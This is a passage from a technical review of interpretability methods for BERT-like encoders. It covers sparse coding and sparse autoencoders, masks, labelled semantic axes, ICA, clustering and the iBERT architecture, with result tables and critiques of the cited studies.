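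To find where a feature emerges, the paper computes an importance score for each layer by averaging the feature's 1,000 largest activations there. Features whose scores peak in the early layers usually stand for a word in a particular sense, while those that peak after layer 6 tend to stand for patterns that span several words. The scores change smoothly from layer to layer, whereas the same scores for BERT's raw coordinates show no clear pattern.

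Some of this smoothness is expected, because skip connections make neighbouring layers similar. The score also depends only on the strongest examples, so a feature can score highly at a layer where it is active on very few tokens.

### The verb "left"

Feature 30 in the dictionary separates the verb "left" from other uses of the word. At layer 0, its top examples mix "left his family" with "left wing", "left hand" and "left halfback". At layer 2, most of the top examples use "left" as a verb, and by layer 4 all of them do.

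To test this, Yun and colleagues took sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, in which people had marked every word's part of speech. At layer 0, the feature's average activation was the same for verbs and other uses, as expected without context. The gap opened at layer 2 and widened at layer 4, where a single threshold separated the two groups almost completely. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to this one activation and compared it with two part-of-speech taggers:

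| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT-base fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Feature 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

Precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of verbs that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. One number per token did as well as a fine-tuned network at identifying verbs.

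However, the regression only had to separate two uses of "left", while the taggers have to label every word in English. Yun and colleagues also chose the feature after seeing that its top examples contained "left". The experiment shows that dictionary learning can isolate a context-dependent distinction, but not how many of the other features are equally clean.

The published examples suggest that some features match their labels only loosely. Feature 30 has the label "leaving, exiting", but its top examples at layer 4 include "left everything to his son" and "left thousands unemployed". Another feature has the label "light", in the sense of what makes things visible, but its examples include two films that show people "in a sympathetic light" or an "unflattering" one. These features seem to follow the word and its part of speech more closely than its exact sense.

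*Sparsity Makes Sense* (Berend, 2020) had already applied sparse contextual vectors to word sense disambiguation in general, the task of deciding which of a word's listed senses a sentence uses. It also tested the vectors on part-of-speech tagging in four treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated sentences, and reports a significant improvement over dense vectors. These results are broader evidence than the test on "left" that sparse coding can preserve what BERT has computed from context. They do not show that people can interpret the features, and some of the gain may come from the sparse vectors being longer, as with static embeddings.

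### Features for patterns

Features that peak in later layers can stand for a pattern without depending on a particular word. Yun and colleagues read the 200 strongest examples of several such features at four layers and counted how many fitted the pattern:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion, such as "120 °F (49 °C)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
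| Sports season, such as "2001–02" | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unit conversion shows how such a feature develops. At layers 4 and 6, the strongest examples already contain brackets, and often numbers, but they are football scorers, journal references and actors' names after the roles they played. Measurements become the main examples only at layer 8. Nobody had designed a probe for unit conversion, and an annotated corpus is unlikely to have a label for it. The main advantage of dictionary learning over probing is that it can find such patterns.

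The percentages apply to features the researchers chose as good illustrations. They also cover only the strongest activations and do not measure how many unit conversions the feature misses.

Yun and colleagues edited a top example for feature 35, which they label "consecutive adjectives", and measured the feature's activation at layer 8. The original example describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

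| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence with three adjectives of praise | 7.9 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
| All but one adjective in the list replaced by an "unknown" token | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that a text activates the feature more strongly the closer it is to the pattern of consecutive adjectives. But the feature may instead represent the language of reviews, in which strings of adjectives are common. The results fit this label at least as well, since removing most of the list reduced the activation less than replacing its adjectives with neutral ones. A classifier for film reviews could use either kind of feature, but an explanation that cited "consecutive adjectives" would be misleading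 if the feature represents review language.

A few features depend on words that are far apart. Feature 297 is active in repetitive texts, such as one in which "can't get you out of my head" occurs twice, and feature 322 is active at the beginning of biographies. To find the words responsible, the researchers used LIME, a general method for explaining predictions. They replaced random words with the "unknown" token many times, recorded the feature's activation each time, and fitted a linear model that gives every word a weight. For the biography feature, the date of birth, name, family relations and career all had large weights. The researchers had to separate these features from those for shorter patterns by hand, because the importance scores could not distinguish them.

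### Replacing repeated inference with an encoder

Yun and colleagues' method is slow to apply. Each round of FISTA multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to compute the error and once to compare it with the directions, so 1,000 rounds take about 2,000 multiplications per token. A sparse autoencoder such as SPINE needs only one. The current standard version is simpler than SPINE:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), x̂ = Dz + b.

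The encoder weights Wₑ and bias bₑ turn the hidden state x into the activations z. ReLU works as in SPINE, but without the cap at 1. The decoder D is the dictionary, b is an offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of them together to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the loss that *SAGE* (2025), a system for explaining SAE features, gives as standard. The second term is the L1 penalty familiar from sparse coding.

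The encoder resembles the first round of sparse coding. If all activations start at zero and the step size is η, the first round gives

α = ReLU(ηΦᵀx − ηλ),

which is a ReLU encoder with weights ηΦᵀ and bias −ηλ. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives several common kinds of SAE from a single update step in this way. A trained encoder can improve on this first round because its weights need not match the dictionary, but it has no later rounds in which to correct mistakes.

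The TopK encoder replaces the penalty by keeping only the k largest activations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a setup in which every direction has length 1 and training minimises only the reconstruction error.

Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), the offset is zero, and the dictionary has three directions. Since x is exactly twice the third direction, the ideal activations are 0, 0 and 2. To keep the example simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary:

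| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Product with x | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| ReLU with a bias of −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| TopK with k = 1 and no bias | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Repeated inference, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 |

The ReLU activations give the reconstruction

0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 1.4).

The squared error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the loss is 0.38. Features 1 and 2 are active only because their directions overlap with that of feature 3, which is half as strong as it should be. Inferring the activations iteratively with the same loss removes the two false activations and lowers the loss to about 0.20. A trained encoder could suppress them with larger negative biases on features 1 and 2, but it would then miss those features when they were weakly present.

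TopK reconstructs x perfectly here because one is the right number of active features for x. In practice k is the same for every token, so a comma gets as many active features as a rare technical term. An L1 penalty allows the number to vary, but it also pulls every activation towards zero, so even repeated inference gives 1.95 instead of 2.

Both encoders produce only non-negative activations. *AbsTopK* argues that this splits two-sided concepts into separate features, such as "male" and "female", or loses one side. Its encoder keeps the k activations, positive or negative, with the largest absolute values. In sentence pairs that differed only in "man" or "woman", one of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Such a dictionary can have fewer features, but each has a positive and a negative side to interpret, as in the rotated word vectors.

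### Sparse autoencoders on BERT itself

Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, trained SAEs on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning tasks were to predict the sentiment of film reviews, the star ratings of Spotify app reviews, and the topics of news headlines. Each SAE expanded the 768 coordinates to 1,024 features and had an L1 weight of 0.001. To interpret an SAE, Nadipalli took the three features whose activations varied most and plotted them for each word of selected test sentences.

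In the film-review data, the layer-3 features of the original BERT were active mainly on prepositions, articles and other general words. After fine-tuning, they were active on "cast", "plot" and "director". A layer-12 feature of the fine-tuned model was strongly active on "The plot was predictable and the acting was terrible" but barely active on a matching positive sentence. Nadipalli concludes that early layers retain general representations, middle layers are transitional, and late layers specialise in the task.

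Three features are too few to support a conclusion about a layer. They make up 0.3% of the 1,024, and they are not a random sample. A feature's variance depends on how large its activations are and how many tokens activate it, so ranking by variance favours strong, broad features. The sentiment feature might be one of hundreds like it or the only one. Reading 50 random features on randomly chosen text would have been more informative, even without formal scoring.

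Nadipalli also trained a separate SAE for each model and did not match features between them. Separate training runs can give different features even on identical data, as Xia and Zhu found with SPINE. A change from prepositions to film vocabulary could therefore come from training separate SAEs as well as from fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how sparse the features were. Nadipalli reports a loss of around 0.0001 but not the number of active features per token, and describes no limit on the decoder's weights. Without one, scaling the activations down and the decoder's weights up can lower the penalty without making the features sparser. The decoder's stated output size is 1,024, although reconstructing a BERT hidden state requires 768. This may be a mistake in the description.

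The paper also presents evidence for specialisation in late layers that does not depend on the SAEs. Nadipalli averaged the hidden states over each data set and compared the averages before and after fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and fell noticeably after layer 10. However, averaging over a whole data set can hide changes in the hidden states of individual words.

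### Protein and retrieval encoders

Larger SAE studies of BERT-like encoders have come from biology. ESM-2 is a family of protein models that learn by masked prediction, like BERT, but with amino acids instead of words. *InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs on layers 1 to 6 of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters, and expanded its 320 coordinates to 10,240 features. It trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings, using data from 5 million proteins. Each SAE trained for 500,000 steps with 2,048 hidden states per step. That is about a billion hidden states, 25 times as many as Yun and colleagues used.

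Biologists have annotated many proteins, so researchers can compare features with existing labels on a large scale. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked 476 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database and counted a concept as found if some feature matched it with an F1 above 0.5. With 20,480 features and 100 active at a time, TopK SAEs found 95 concepts in a model with 8 million parameters and 233 in one with 3 billion. A different SAE design found 72 and 233 in the same two models, so model size mattered far more than the type of SAE. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, which puts it between the two, and its size may limit how many clean features anyone can extract from it.

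In the larger model, the 233 concepts matched an average of more than ten features each, for a total of 2,461 feature-concept pairs, so a concept found in the model may not have a single feature that represents it. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks for more specific meanings by comparing features of the small ESM-2 model with the protein's local geometry at each amino acid.

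Most of these studies train a separate SAE for each layer. *SAE-RNA* (2025), for example, trains one for every layer of the RNA model RiNALMo. Separate dictionaries can fit each layer more closely, but feature 30 at layer 2 then does not correspond to feature 30 at layer 4. Yun and colleagues could follow "left" through BERT only because all the layers shared one dictionary.

The most direct recent evidence on text encoders comes from research on search. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the final hidden states of three encoders fine-tuned for retrieval, with plain BERT as a control. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token, and took less than two hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. They then treated the features as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents higher when they contain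 the query's terms, especially rare ones.

The table gives average scores on 15 search data sets, from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top ten results:

| Encoder | Its usual scoring | BM25 on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Plain BERT | – | 0.245 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419, so the features from plain BERT performed much worse than words. Clavié and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns the necessary information during fine-tuning for retrieval. This is a reason to try an encoder fine-tuned for retrieval alongside plain BERT when building a text classifier. Plain BERT's features might still work well for classification, because a classifier can learn from labelled examples which features to ignore, whereas BM25 weights each feature by how common it is.

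The researchers also had the language model Gemini 3 Pro sort the features into three types. About a third were lexical, such as one for the word "bridge" in any context. About a tenth stood for a narrow concept, such as buying, and the rest for a broad topic, such as archaeology. The researchers reviewed 500 of these annotations and agreed with all of them, but reviewers who see a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one.

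An SAE can also take a single vector for a whole sentence, which removes the need to combine the features of separate tokens. Pochinkov and Darmawan (2025), in *SONAR SAEs*, expanded the 1,024 numbers of SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to 131,072 features with 64 active. These dictionaries differ greatly in relative size:

| Encoder | Coordinates | Features | Features per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
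| BERT-base, Nadipalli | 768 | 1,024 | 1.3 |
| BERT-base, Clavié and colleagues | 768 | 32,768 | 43 |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 320 | 10,240 | 32 |
| SONAR | 1,024 | 131,072 | 128 |

There is no agreed way to choose the number of features. Clavié and colleagues found that using more did not meaningfully improve retrieval, but they did not test whether it made the features easier for people to interpret.

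Good reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on sentence representations and compared the features with known concepts, each a word in a particular grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the representations well but matched the concepts less closely than SAEs trained with the concepts as labels. *ProtSAE* (2025) likewise uses biological annotations to guide training instead of only labelling the features afterwards. However, such labels would not have led anyone to BERT's feature for unit conversion.

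## Alternatives: masks, labelled axes, clusters and encoders trained to be interpretable

Sparse coding returns thousands of features, and people have to work out what each one means. If they already know which properties matter, such as sentiment or word sense, they can use labels to look for them directly. Other methods need no labels but return fewer or simpler units than sparse coding with a large dictionary. The encoder iBERT builds the decomposition into the network.

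| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Examples that agree on one property and differ on another | A part of BERT, or a set of its coordinates, for each property |
| Labelled axes | Ratings or category labels for words | One number per rating scale or category |
| Independent component analysis | Hidden states | Up to 768 unnamed coordinates in BERT-base |
| Clustering | Hidden states, then people to name the groups | One group per token |
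| iBERT | A new round of training, with examples of the properties of interest | Eight removable parts per vector |

### Masks inside the network

To separate sentiment from genre in film reviews, Zhang and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and learned which parts of the network to switch off. Each property gets its own mask M, a pattern of ones and zeros that multiplies either a layer's weights W or the numbers h that enter it:

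h′ = h(W ∘ M) or h′ = (h ∘ M)W,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. They masked only the last six layers. Running a review through BERT with the sentiment mask gives its sentiment vector, and running it again with the genre mask gives its genre vector.

Training uses triplets of texts. For example, x₀ could be a positive review of a drama, x₁ a positive review of a horror film and x₂ a negative review of a drama. The sentiment vector of x₀ should be closer to that of x₁, and its genre vector should be closer to that of x₂. If z stands for the sentiment vectors, the loss is

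max(‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + 2, 0),

which is zero once x₂ is at least 2 units further away than x₁. The genre loss swaps x₁ and x₂. Another term counts the positions where both masks are 1, to discourage overlap. If the texts have class labels, a third term trains a classifier on each vector.

Since a mask entry can only be 0 or 1, gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore stored a real number for each entry and rounded it to 1 if it reached a threshold and to 0 otherwise. They computed the gradient at the rounded value and used that gradient to update the stored number.

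The researchers tested the masks on data with a misleading correlation. In the training data, 85% of drama reviews were positive and 85% of horror reviews were negative. In the test data, all four combinations were equally common, so a model that guessed sentiment from genre would do badly. A second experiment did the same with the toxicity of tweets and their writers' self-reported race, a stand-in for dialect. To measure leakage, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a small network to predict the unwanted property from its output. A leakage of 50% means the network did no better than chance.

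| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Genre leakage | Toxicity accuracy | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 82.3% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 87.5% | 85.5% | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 80.3% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Masked weights | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| Masked hidden units | 88.0% | 79.0% | 71.4% | 63.5% |

Adversarial training changes BERT's weights so that a second classifier fails to predict the unwanted property. The masks leaked less of that property than adversarial training did, with similar or better accuracy, and left the weights unchanged. They also reduced the gap between Black and white authors in how often the classifier correctly labelled toxic and non-toxic tweets. But the separation was only partial, as a small network could still correctly predict genre from the best sentiment vectors 72% of the time.

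The advantage of masking depends on the misleading correlation. With the 85–15 split, the masked model had an accuracy of 77.0% on the worst of the four combinations, against 69.3% for fine-tuning and 72.0% for adversarial training. When sentiment and genre were uncorrelated in training, fine-tuning did slightly better than masking, both on average (88.5% vs. 86.8%) and on the worst combination (86.0% vs. 85.3%). The results also vary between experiments, with fine-tuned BERT averaging 84.3% in this comparison but 87.5% in the main one, although the split appears to be the same.

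For syntax and semantics, Zhang and colleagues generated the triplets automatically. They translated a sentence into Czech and back to get one with a similar meaning but different syntax. To get one with similar syntax but a different meaning, they kept the function words and replaced the content words with others that BERT predicted. The resulting syntax vectors did better than ordinary BERT embeddings at predicting tree depth and main constituents, but considerably worse at tasks that depend on meaning. However, syntax in these triplets is whatever stays the same when the content words change, so a vector that mainly recorded the function words could also satisfy them.

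Masks are better than sparse coding when the goal is to keep one known property from influencing decisions about another. Every sentiment-genre triplet contains at least one review with an uncommon combination, such as a positive review of a horror film, so the method fails if the data has no such combinations. Masks also leave the individual coordinates uninterpreted. A classifier can use the sentiment vector without the genre vector, but no one can tell from the sentiment vector's coordinates whether the reviewer disliked the acting or the plot.

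### Selecting coordinates

A mask can also act on finished hidden states. In *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection*, Choi (2023) tried to isolate the coordinates that carry word sense in cased BERT-base. The task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as one about raising chickens and one about raising questions.

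The mask keeps 128 of the 768 coordinates at each of the 12 layers. Choi trained it on triplets in which two occurrences of a word share a sense and the third has a different one. For a new pair of sentences, the method computes the cosine similarity between the two occurrences at every layer, and a linear classifier weighs the 12 similarities to reach a decision. CoarseWSD-20 covers 20 ambiguous words, and SemCor covers more than 20,000 words:

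| Hidden states compared | CoarseWSD-20 | SemCor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last four layers | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| Each layer separately | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Each layer separately, 128 coordinates | 80.2% | 78.1% |

Choi concludes that some of BERT's coordinates are noise with respect to word sense. But only the mask was trained on sense labels, so part of the gain over the unmasked similarities may come from the labels. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to train a linear transformation of all 768 coordinates. The gain was also marginal for the uncased version of BERT, which was more accurate to begin with.

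The classifier gave the largest weight to layer 12 and negative weights to layers 1, 2, 7 and 8. Layers 7 and 8 may still contain information about word sense. Similarities at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so a classifier can give one layer a large positive weight and offset it with a negative weight on the next.

In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh searched for coordinates that encode ten properties, including negation, tense and quantity. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one property. One of their methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, checks whether a coordinate tends to shift in the same direction from the first sentence to the second. Testing 768 coordinates requires a strict threshold, because about 38 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance.

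The main advantage of selecting coordinates is convenience. A search engine that has stored BERT vectors for its documents can apply a mask to them without running BERT again. But a mask can only keep or drop BERT's existing axes, and a property that lies along a diagonal direction will be spread over many of them.

### Axes that people have named

Another way to use labels is to decide on the axes first and then compute each word's position on them. In 2016, Binder and colleagues published 65 such axes, which cover aspects of meaning such as shape, sound and emotion. Researchers believe that all 65 correspond to activity in the brain, but have shown this for only some. Volunteers rated 535 words on each axis from 0 to 6. These ratings make it easy to see how "raspberry" differs from "mosquito", but collecting them for a full vocabulary would be too expensive.

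In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020) predicted the ratings from hidden states. They averaged BERT's vectors for each of the 535 words over 250 random sentences containing it. For each axis, they then trained a network with three hidden layers and tested it on words it had not seen. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average rating.

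At the best layer, the mean R² over all axes was 0.667 for BERT-base and 0.679 for BERT-large. Numberbatch, a set of static embeddings that also uses a hand-built network of concepts, reached 0.646. The gap may be small because some of the random sentences used a word in a different sense from the one the volunteers had rated. The ratings for "arm", for example, describe a limb and not a weapon. When Turton and colleagues picked ten sentences per word that used the rated sense, BERT-large's score rose to 0.729.

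The axes vary widely in quality. R² was about 0.8 for shape but about 0.3 for slowness, so the predicted "slow" axis accounts for less than a third of the variation in people's ratings. An explanation that cites this axis would sound as clear as one that cites shape, but would be much less reliable. The volunteers rated words without context, so these scores apply to average vectors and do not measure accuracy for a single occurrence of a word, which is what a text classifier would use.

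Most of the axes were easiest to predict from BERT's later layers, and a small group from the middle ones. This pattern may not hold in general. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compared several language models and found that the easiest layers to read such properties from depend on the model's architecture and on how researchers extract the vectors.

Ficsor and Berend (2021), in *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, used categories instead of ratings. Their 45 axes are the broad word classes of the lexical database WordNet, such as noun.body for parts of the body and verb.motion for verbs of movement. The training data were sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. The method has four steps:

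1. Average the last four layers' hidden states for each word and, optionally, replace the result with a sparse code.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. For each coordinate and category, measure how much the coordinate's values differ between words in the category and all other words. Use this distance as a weight, with a minus sign if the category has the lower average.
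4. Compute a word's position on each axis as the weighted sum of its coordinates, with an adjustment for how common the category is.

The distance in the third step is the Hellinger distance. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

H = √(1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))).

If both standard deviations are 1, H is 0 when the means are equal, 0.63 when they differ by 2 and 0.93 when they differ by 4. But H also depends on differences in spread. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, it is 0.47, even though a high value on that coordinate is no more typical of one group than a low value. A tiny difference between the means would then decide the sign of a large weight.

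To test the axes, Ficsor and Berend predicted each word's category from its highest coordinate. These are their results for cased BERT-base:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled axes from dense vectors | 65.0% |
| Labelled axes from sparse codes | 69.5% |
| Berend's earlier method, from sparse codes | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression on 45 principal components | 57.5% |
| Logistic regression on the full dense vectors | 74.0% |

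Sparse coding raised the accuracy of the labelled axes by 4.5 points, so the two approaches work well together. The dictionary had 3,000 directions, and the labels were used to convert the resulting features into 45 named numbers.

Logistic regression could also provide labelled axes, although Ficsor and Berend treat it as the uninterpretable alternative. Like their method, it computes a score for each of the 45 categories as a weighted sum of the coordinates, and its scores are more accurate. Its weights are harder to explain individually because training adjusts them jointly, whereas each weight in Ficsor and Berend's method comes from comparing one coordinate with one category. Being able to explain each weight may not help much in practice, since a reader can't follow a sum of 3,000 terms.

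Two axes with the same label may not measure the same thing. Ficsor and Berend compared their BERT-base axes with those from Berend's earlier method for the same 45 categories. The average rank correlation between axes with the same label was only 0.35.

Labelled axes make sense when explanations have to use a vocabulary that people agreed on in advance. Concept bottleneck classifiers, which base each decision on a fixed list of named concepts, need such axes. However, any distinction missing from the list is lost. In *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that predefined dimensions are often too broad. They split word embeddings into several smaller vectors to find finer distinctions.

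### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) changes the axes without any labels. It usually starts with the same whitening step. Suppose that the hidden states have mean zero and arise as x = As from independent factors s with variance 1. If V is the whitening matrix, then

I = E[(Vx)(Vx)ᵀ] = (VA)(VA)ᵀ,

so VA is orthogonal and only a rotation remains to be found. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates look least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals E[s⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

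If tense and number are independent factors that take the values +1 and −1 equally often, each has an excess kurtosis of 1 − 3 = −2. An equal mixture of the two, (s₁ + s₂)/√2, is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 the rest. Its average fourth power is 2, so its excess kurtosis is 2 − 3 = −1. The mixture is closer to a Gaussian, so ICA selects the separate factors.

ICA assumes that components are independent, but real properties of text are often correlated. In the film reviews that Zhang and colleagues sampled from, almost three quarters were positive reviews of dramas or negative reviews of horror films, and the correlation between sentiment and genre was 0.47. Components found after whitening are uncorrelated, so ICA could not return both sentiment and genre as separate components on those reviews. A mask trained on triplets can separate them because the triplets contain examples where they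 differ.

ICA is attractive as a first look at a layer because it needs no dictionary size or sparsity penalty, and keeping all 768 components reproduces the hidden states exactly. But it can't return more components than the layer has coordinates, so it will miss some features if BERT represents thousands in superposition. People also have to name the components afterwards, interpreting both the positive and negative ends of each.

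### Clusters of similar vectors

Clustering looks for concepts in groups of similar vectors instead of in coordinates. Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, grouped the vectors of individual word occurrences by similarity and then asked people to interpret the groups. Because people label the groups only after they are formed, the method can find concepts that nobody had listed. The released data set has 174 concept labels and about a million annotated occurrences. Some concepts, such as types of animals and demographic groups, do not match the categories of standard linguistic annotation. Others combine several properties, such as a meaning and a grammatical form.

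Such combinations are expected, because a clustering is a sparse code in which every token has exactly one active feature. A past-tense verb of motion can't belong to both a past-tense group and a motion group. If ten yes-or-no properties vary independently, a clustering needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups to represent every combination, while a dictionary could represent them all with ten features.

Clusters also reflect the largest differences between vectors, which may not be the ones a researcher cares about. For instance, Jawahar and colleagues found that clusters from BERT's upper layers matched phrase types poorly.

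Clustering is a good way to explore a layer when annotators have little time. Each token belongs to only one group, and annotators can interpret the group by reading its members in their sentences. The groups are less suitable as input to a text classifier, because they treat two tokens in the same group as identical and two in different groups as unrelated.

### Retrofitting or retraining

Like sparse coding, all these methods start from a network that has already been trained. The reasons for working this way are mainly practical. It works on any model whose hidden states are available, including one that a company already uses, and doesn't require the original training corpus. It also takes little compute. Yun and colleagues trained their dictionary in two days on one graphics card.

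Trifonov and colleagues argued for building sparsity into training. Training a network to produce dense vectors does not push it to keep different properties separate, so they thought the properties were less likely to be separable afterwards. Their results with sentence vectors fit this argument, because accuracy on question type fell much less when they made the vectors sparse during training than when they fitted a dictionary afterwards.

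That experiment used a small recurrent network, so the difference may not be the same size in BERT. The clean feature that Yun and colleagues found for the verb "left" shows that at least some properties can be separated after training. Retraining also produces a different encoder, whose features describe it rather than the original BERT.

### How iBERT composes its vectors

In iBERT (interpretable-BERT), every output vector is a sum of parts that a user can inspect or remove. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2026), in *iBERT*, adapted the design from Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models that generate text from left to right. iBERT reads the whole text at once, as BERT does, and computes its vectors in three steps:

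1. A small network turns the static embedding of each token into eight sense vectors of 768 numbers each. They don't depend on the sentence, so "crane" always has the same eight.
2. A transformer reads the sentence and computes weights. The weight α_{ℓij} sets how much sense ℓ of token j contributes to the vector of token i.
3. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the sense vectors of all n tokens:

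oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α_{ℓij} c(xⱼ)_ℓ,

where c(xⱼ)_ℓ is sense ℓ of token j.

Context can therefore change only the weights. In "the crane waded into the marsh", the vector for "crane" may include large contributions from the senses of "waded" and "marsh". If a linear classifier is applied to the average of these vectors, its score is exactly a sum with one term for each sense of each word. Ordinary BERT has no such breakdown because its output is the result of many nonlinear steps.

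Anand and colleagues describe each vector as a sparse, non-negative mixture. The weights are non-negative, though the sense vectors can contain negative numbers. It is less clear why the mixture counts as sparse, since the weights come from a softmax function, which never produces exact zeros, and the training objective has no sparsity penalty. In a sentence of 19 tokens, all 8 × 19 = 152 sense vectors contribute to every output. The 768 coordinates of each sense vector have no labels, so iBERT separates blocks of information rather than individual coordinates.

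### How iBERT was trained

Anand and colleagues first trained iBERT to predict masked words in a sample of web text, then trained it on triplets of sentences in which two share a style and the third does not. One set has 50,000 synthetic triplets and covers 40 contrasts, such as formal and informal or with and without emojis. Another set has 40,000 triplets from Reddit and treats sentences by the same author as having the same style.

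The main text says that the masked-word training started from scratch, but the appendix says that the encoder started with the weights of ModernBERT, a 2025 successor to BERT. If the appendix is right, iBERT is a conversion of an existing encoder, which takes much less compute than full pretraining. The amount of text is also uncertain. The paper reports 142 epochs on a sample of 750 billion tokens in about four days on four A100 cards, but the cards could hardly process that much text even once in that time.

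To represent a whole sentence, iBERT can average all the senses equally, keep only the strongest one, or blend them. The blend gives sense ℓ the weight

π_ℓ = exp(S_ℓ/τ) / Σₘ exp(Sₘ/τ),

where S_ℓ is the total length of that sense's contributions over all tokens. With two senses of strength 12 and 10, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 for τ = 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 for τ = 10.

### Accuracy against an ordinary encoder

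For comparison, Anand and colleagues trained an ordinary dense encoder from the same starting weights on the same data. They call it BERT. The table gives results after training on the synthetic triplets, with a maximum text length of 128 or 512 tokens. The first two tests report accuracy at recognising styles and at telling opposite styles apart. The authorship score measures how well the vectors show whether two texts have the same author, and 50 means chance:

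| Encoder | Recognising styles, 128 / 512 | Opposite styles, 128 / 512 | Authorship, 128 / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 31.6 / 30.6 | 91.5 / 91.7 | 60.6 / 63.5 |
| iBERT, equal average | 37.5 / 38.9 | 92.3 / 92.0 | 60.9 / 59.5 |
| iBERT, strongest sense | 28.5 / 31.4 | 88.7 / 91.1 | 59.0 / 59.4 |
| iBERT, blend with τ = 1 | 38.3 / 38.2 | 92.8 / 92.0 | 58.2 / 59.4 |

The 6 to 8 point gain in recognising styles is far larger than the variation over five training runs. Averaging the senses equally did about as well as blending them, while keeping a single sense removed most or all of the gain, so the benefit seems to come from having several senses rather than choosing among them. iBERT also has 171 million parameters to the dense encoder's 150 million, and its 128-token version took more than three times as long to train on masked words, so its design may not explain the whole gain.

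The other two tests showed little or no gain. On authorship with longer texts, iBERT scored about 4 points lower than the dense encoder. Anand and colleagues suggest that the dense encoder benefits from mixing style with topic, since texts by one author often share a topic.

The results also depend heavily on the training examples. Training on only the Reddit triplets reduced accuracy on opposite styles to 27.5% for the dense encoder and to about 7% or 8% for iBERT with 128 tokens. If this is a choice between two options, both encoders usually chose the wrong one. Anand and colleagues conclude that the architecture can't separate styles without clean examples of them.

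### Whether each sense has its own meaning

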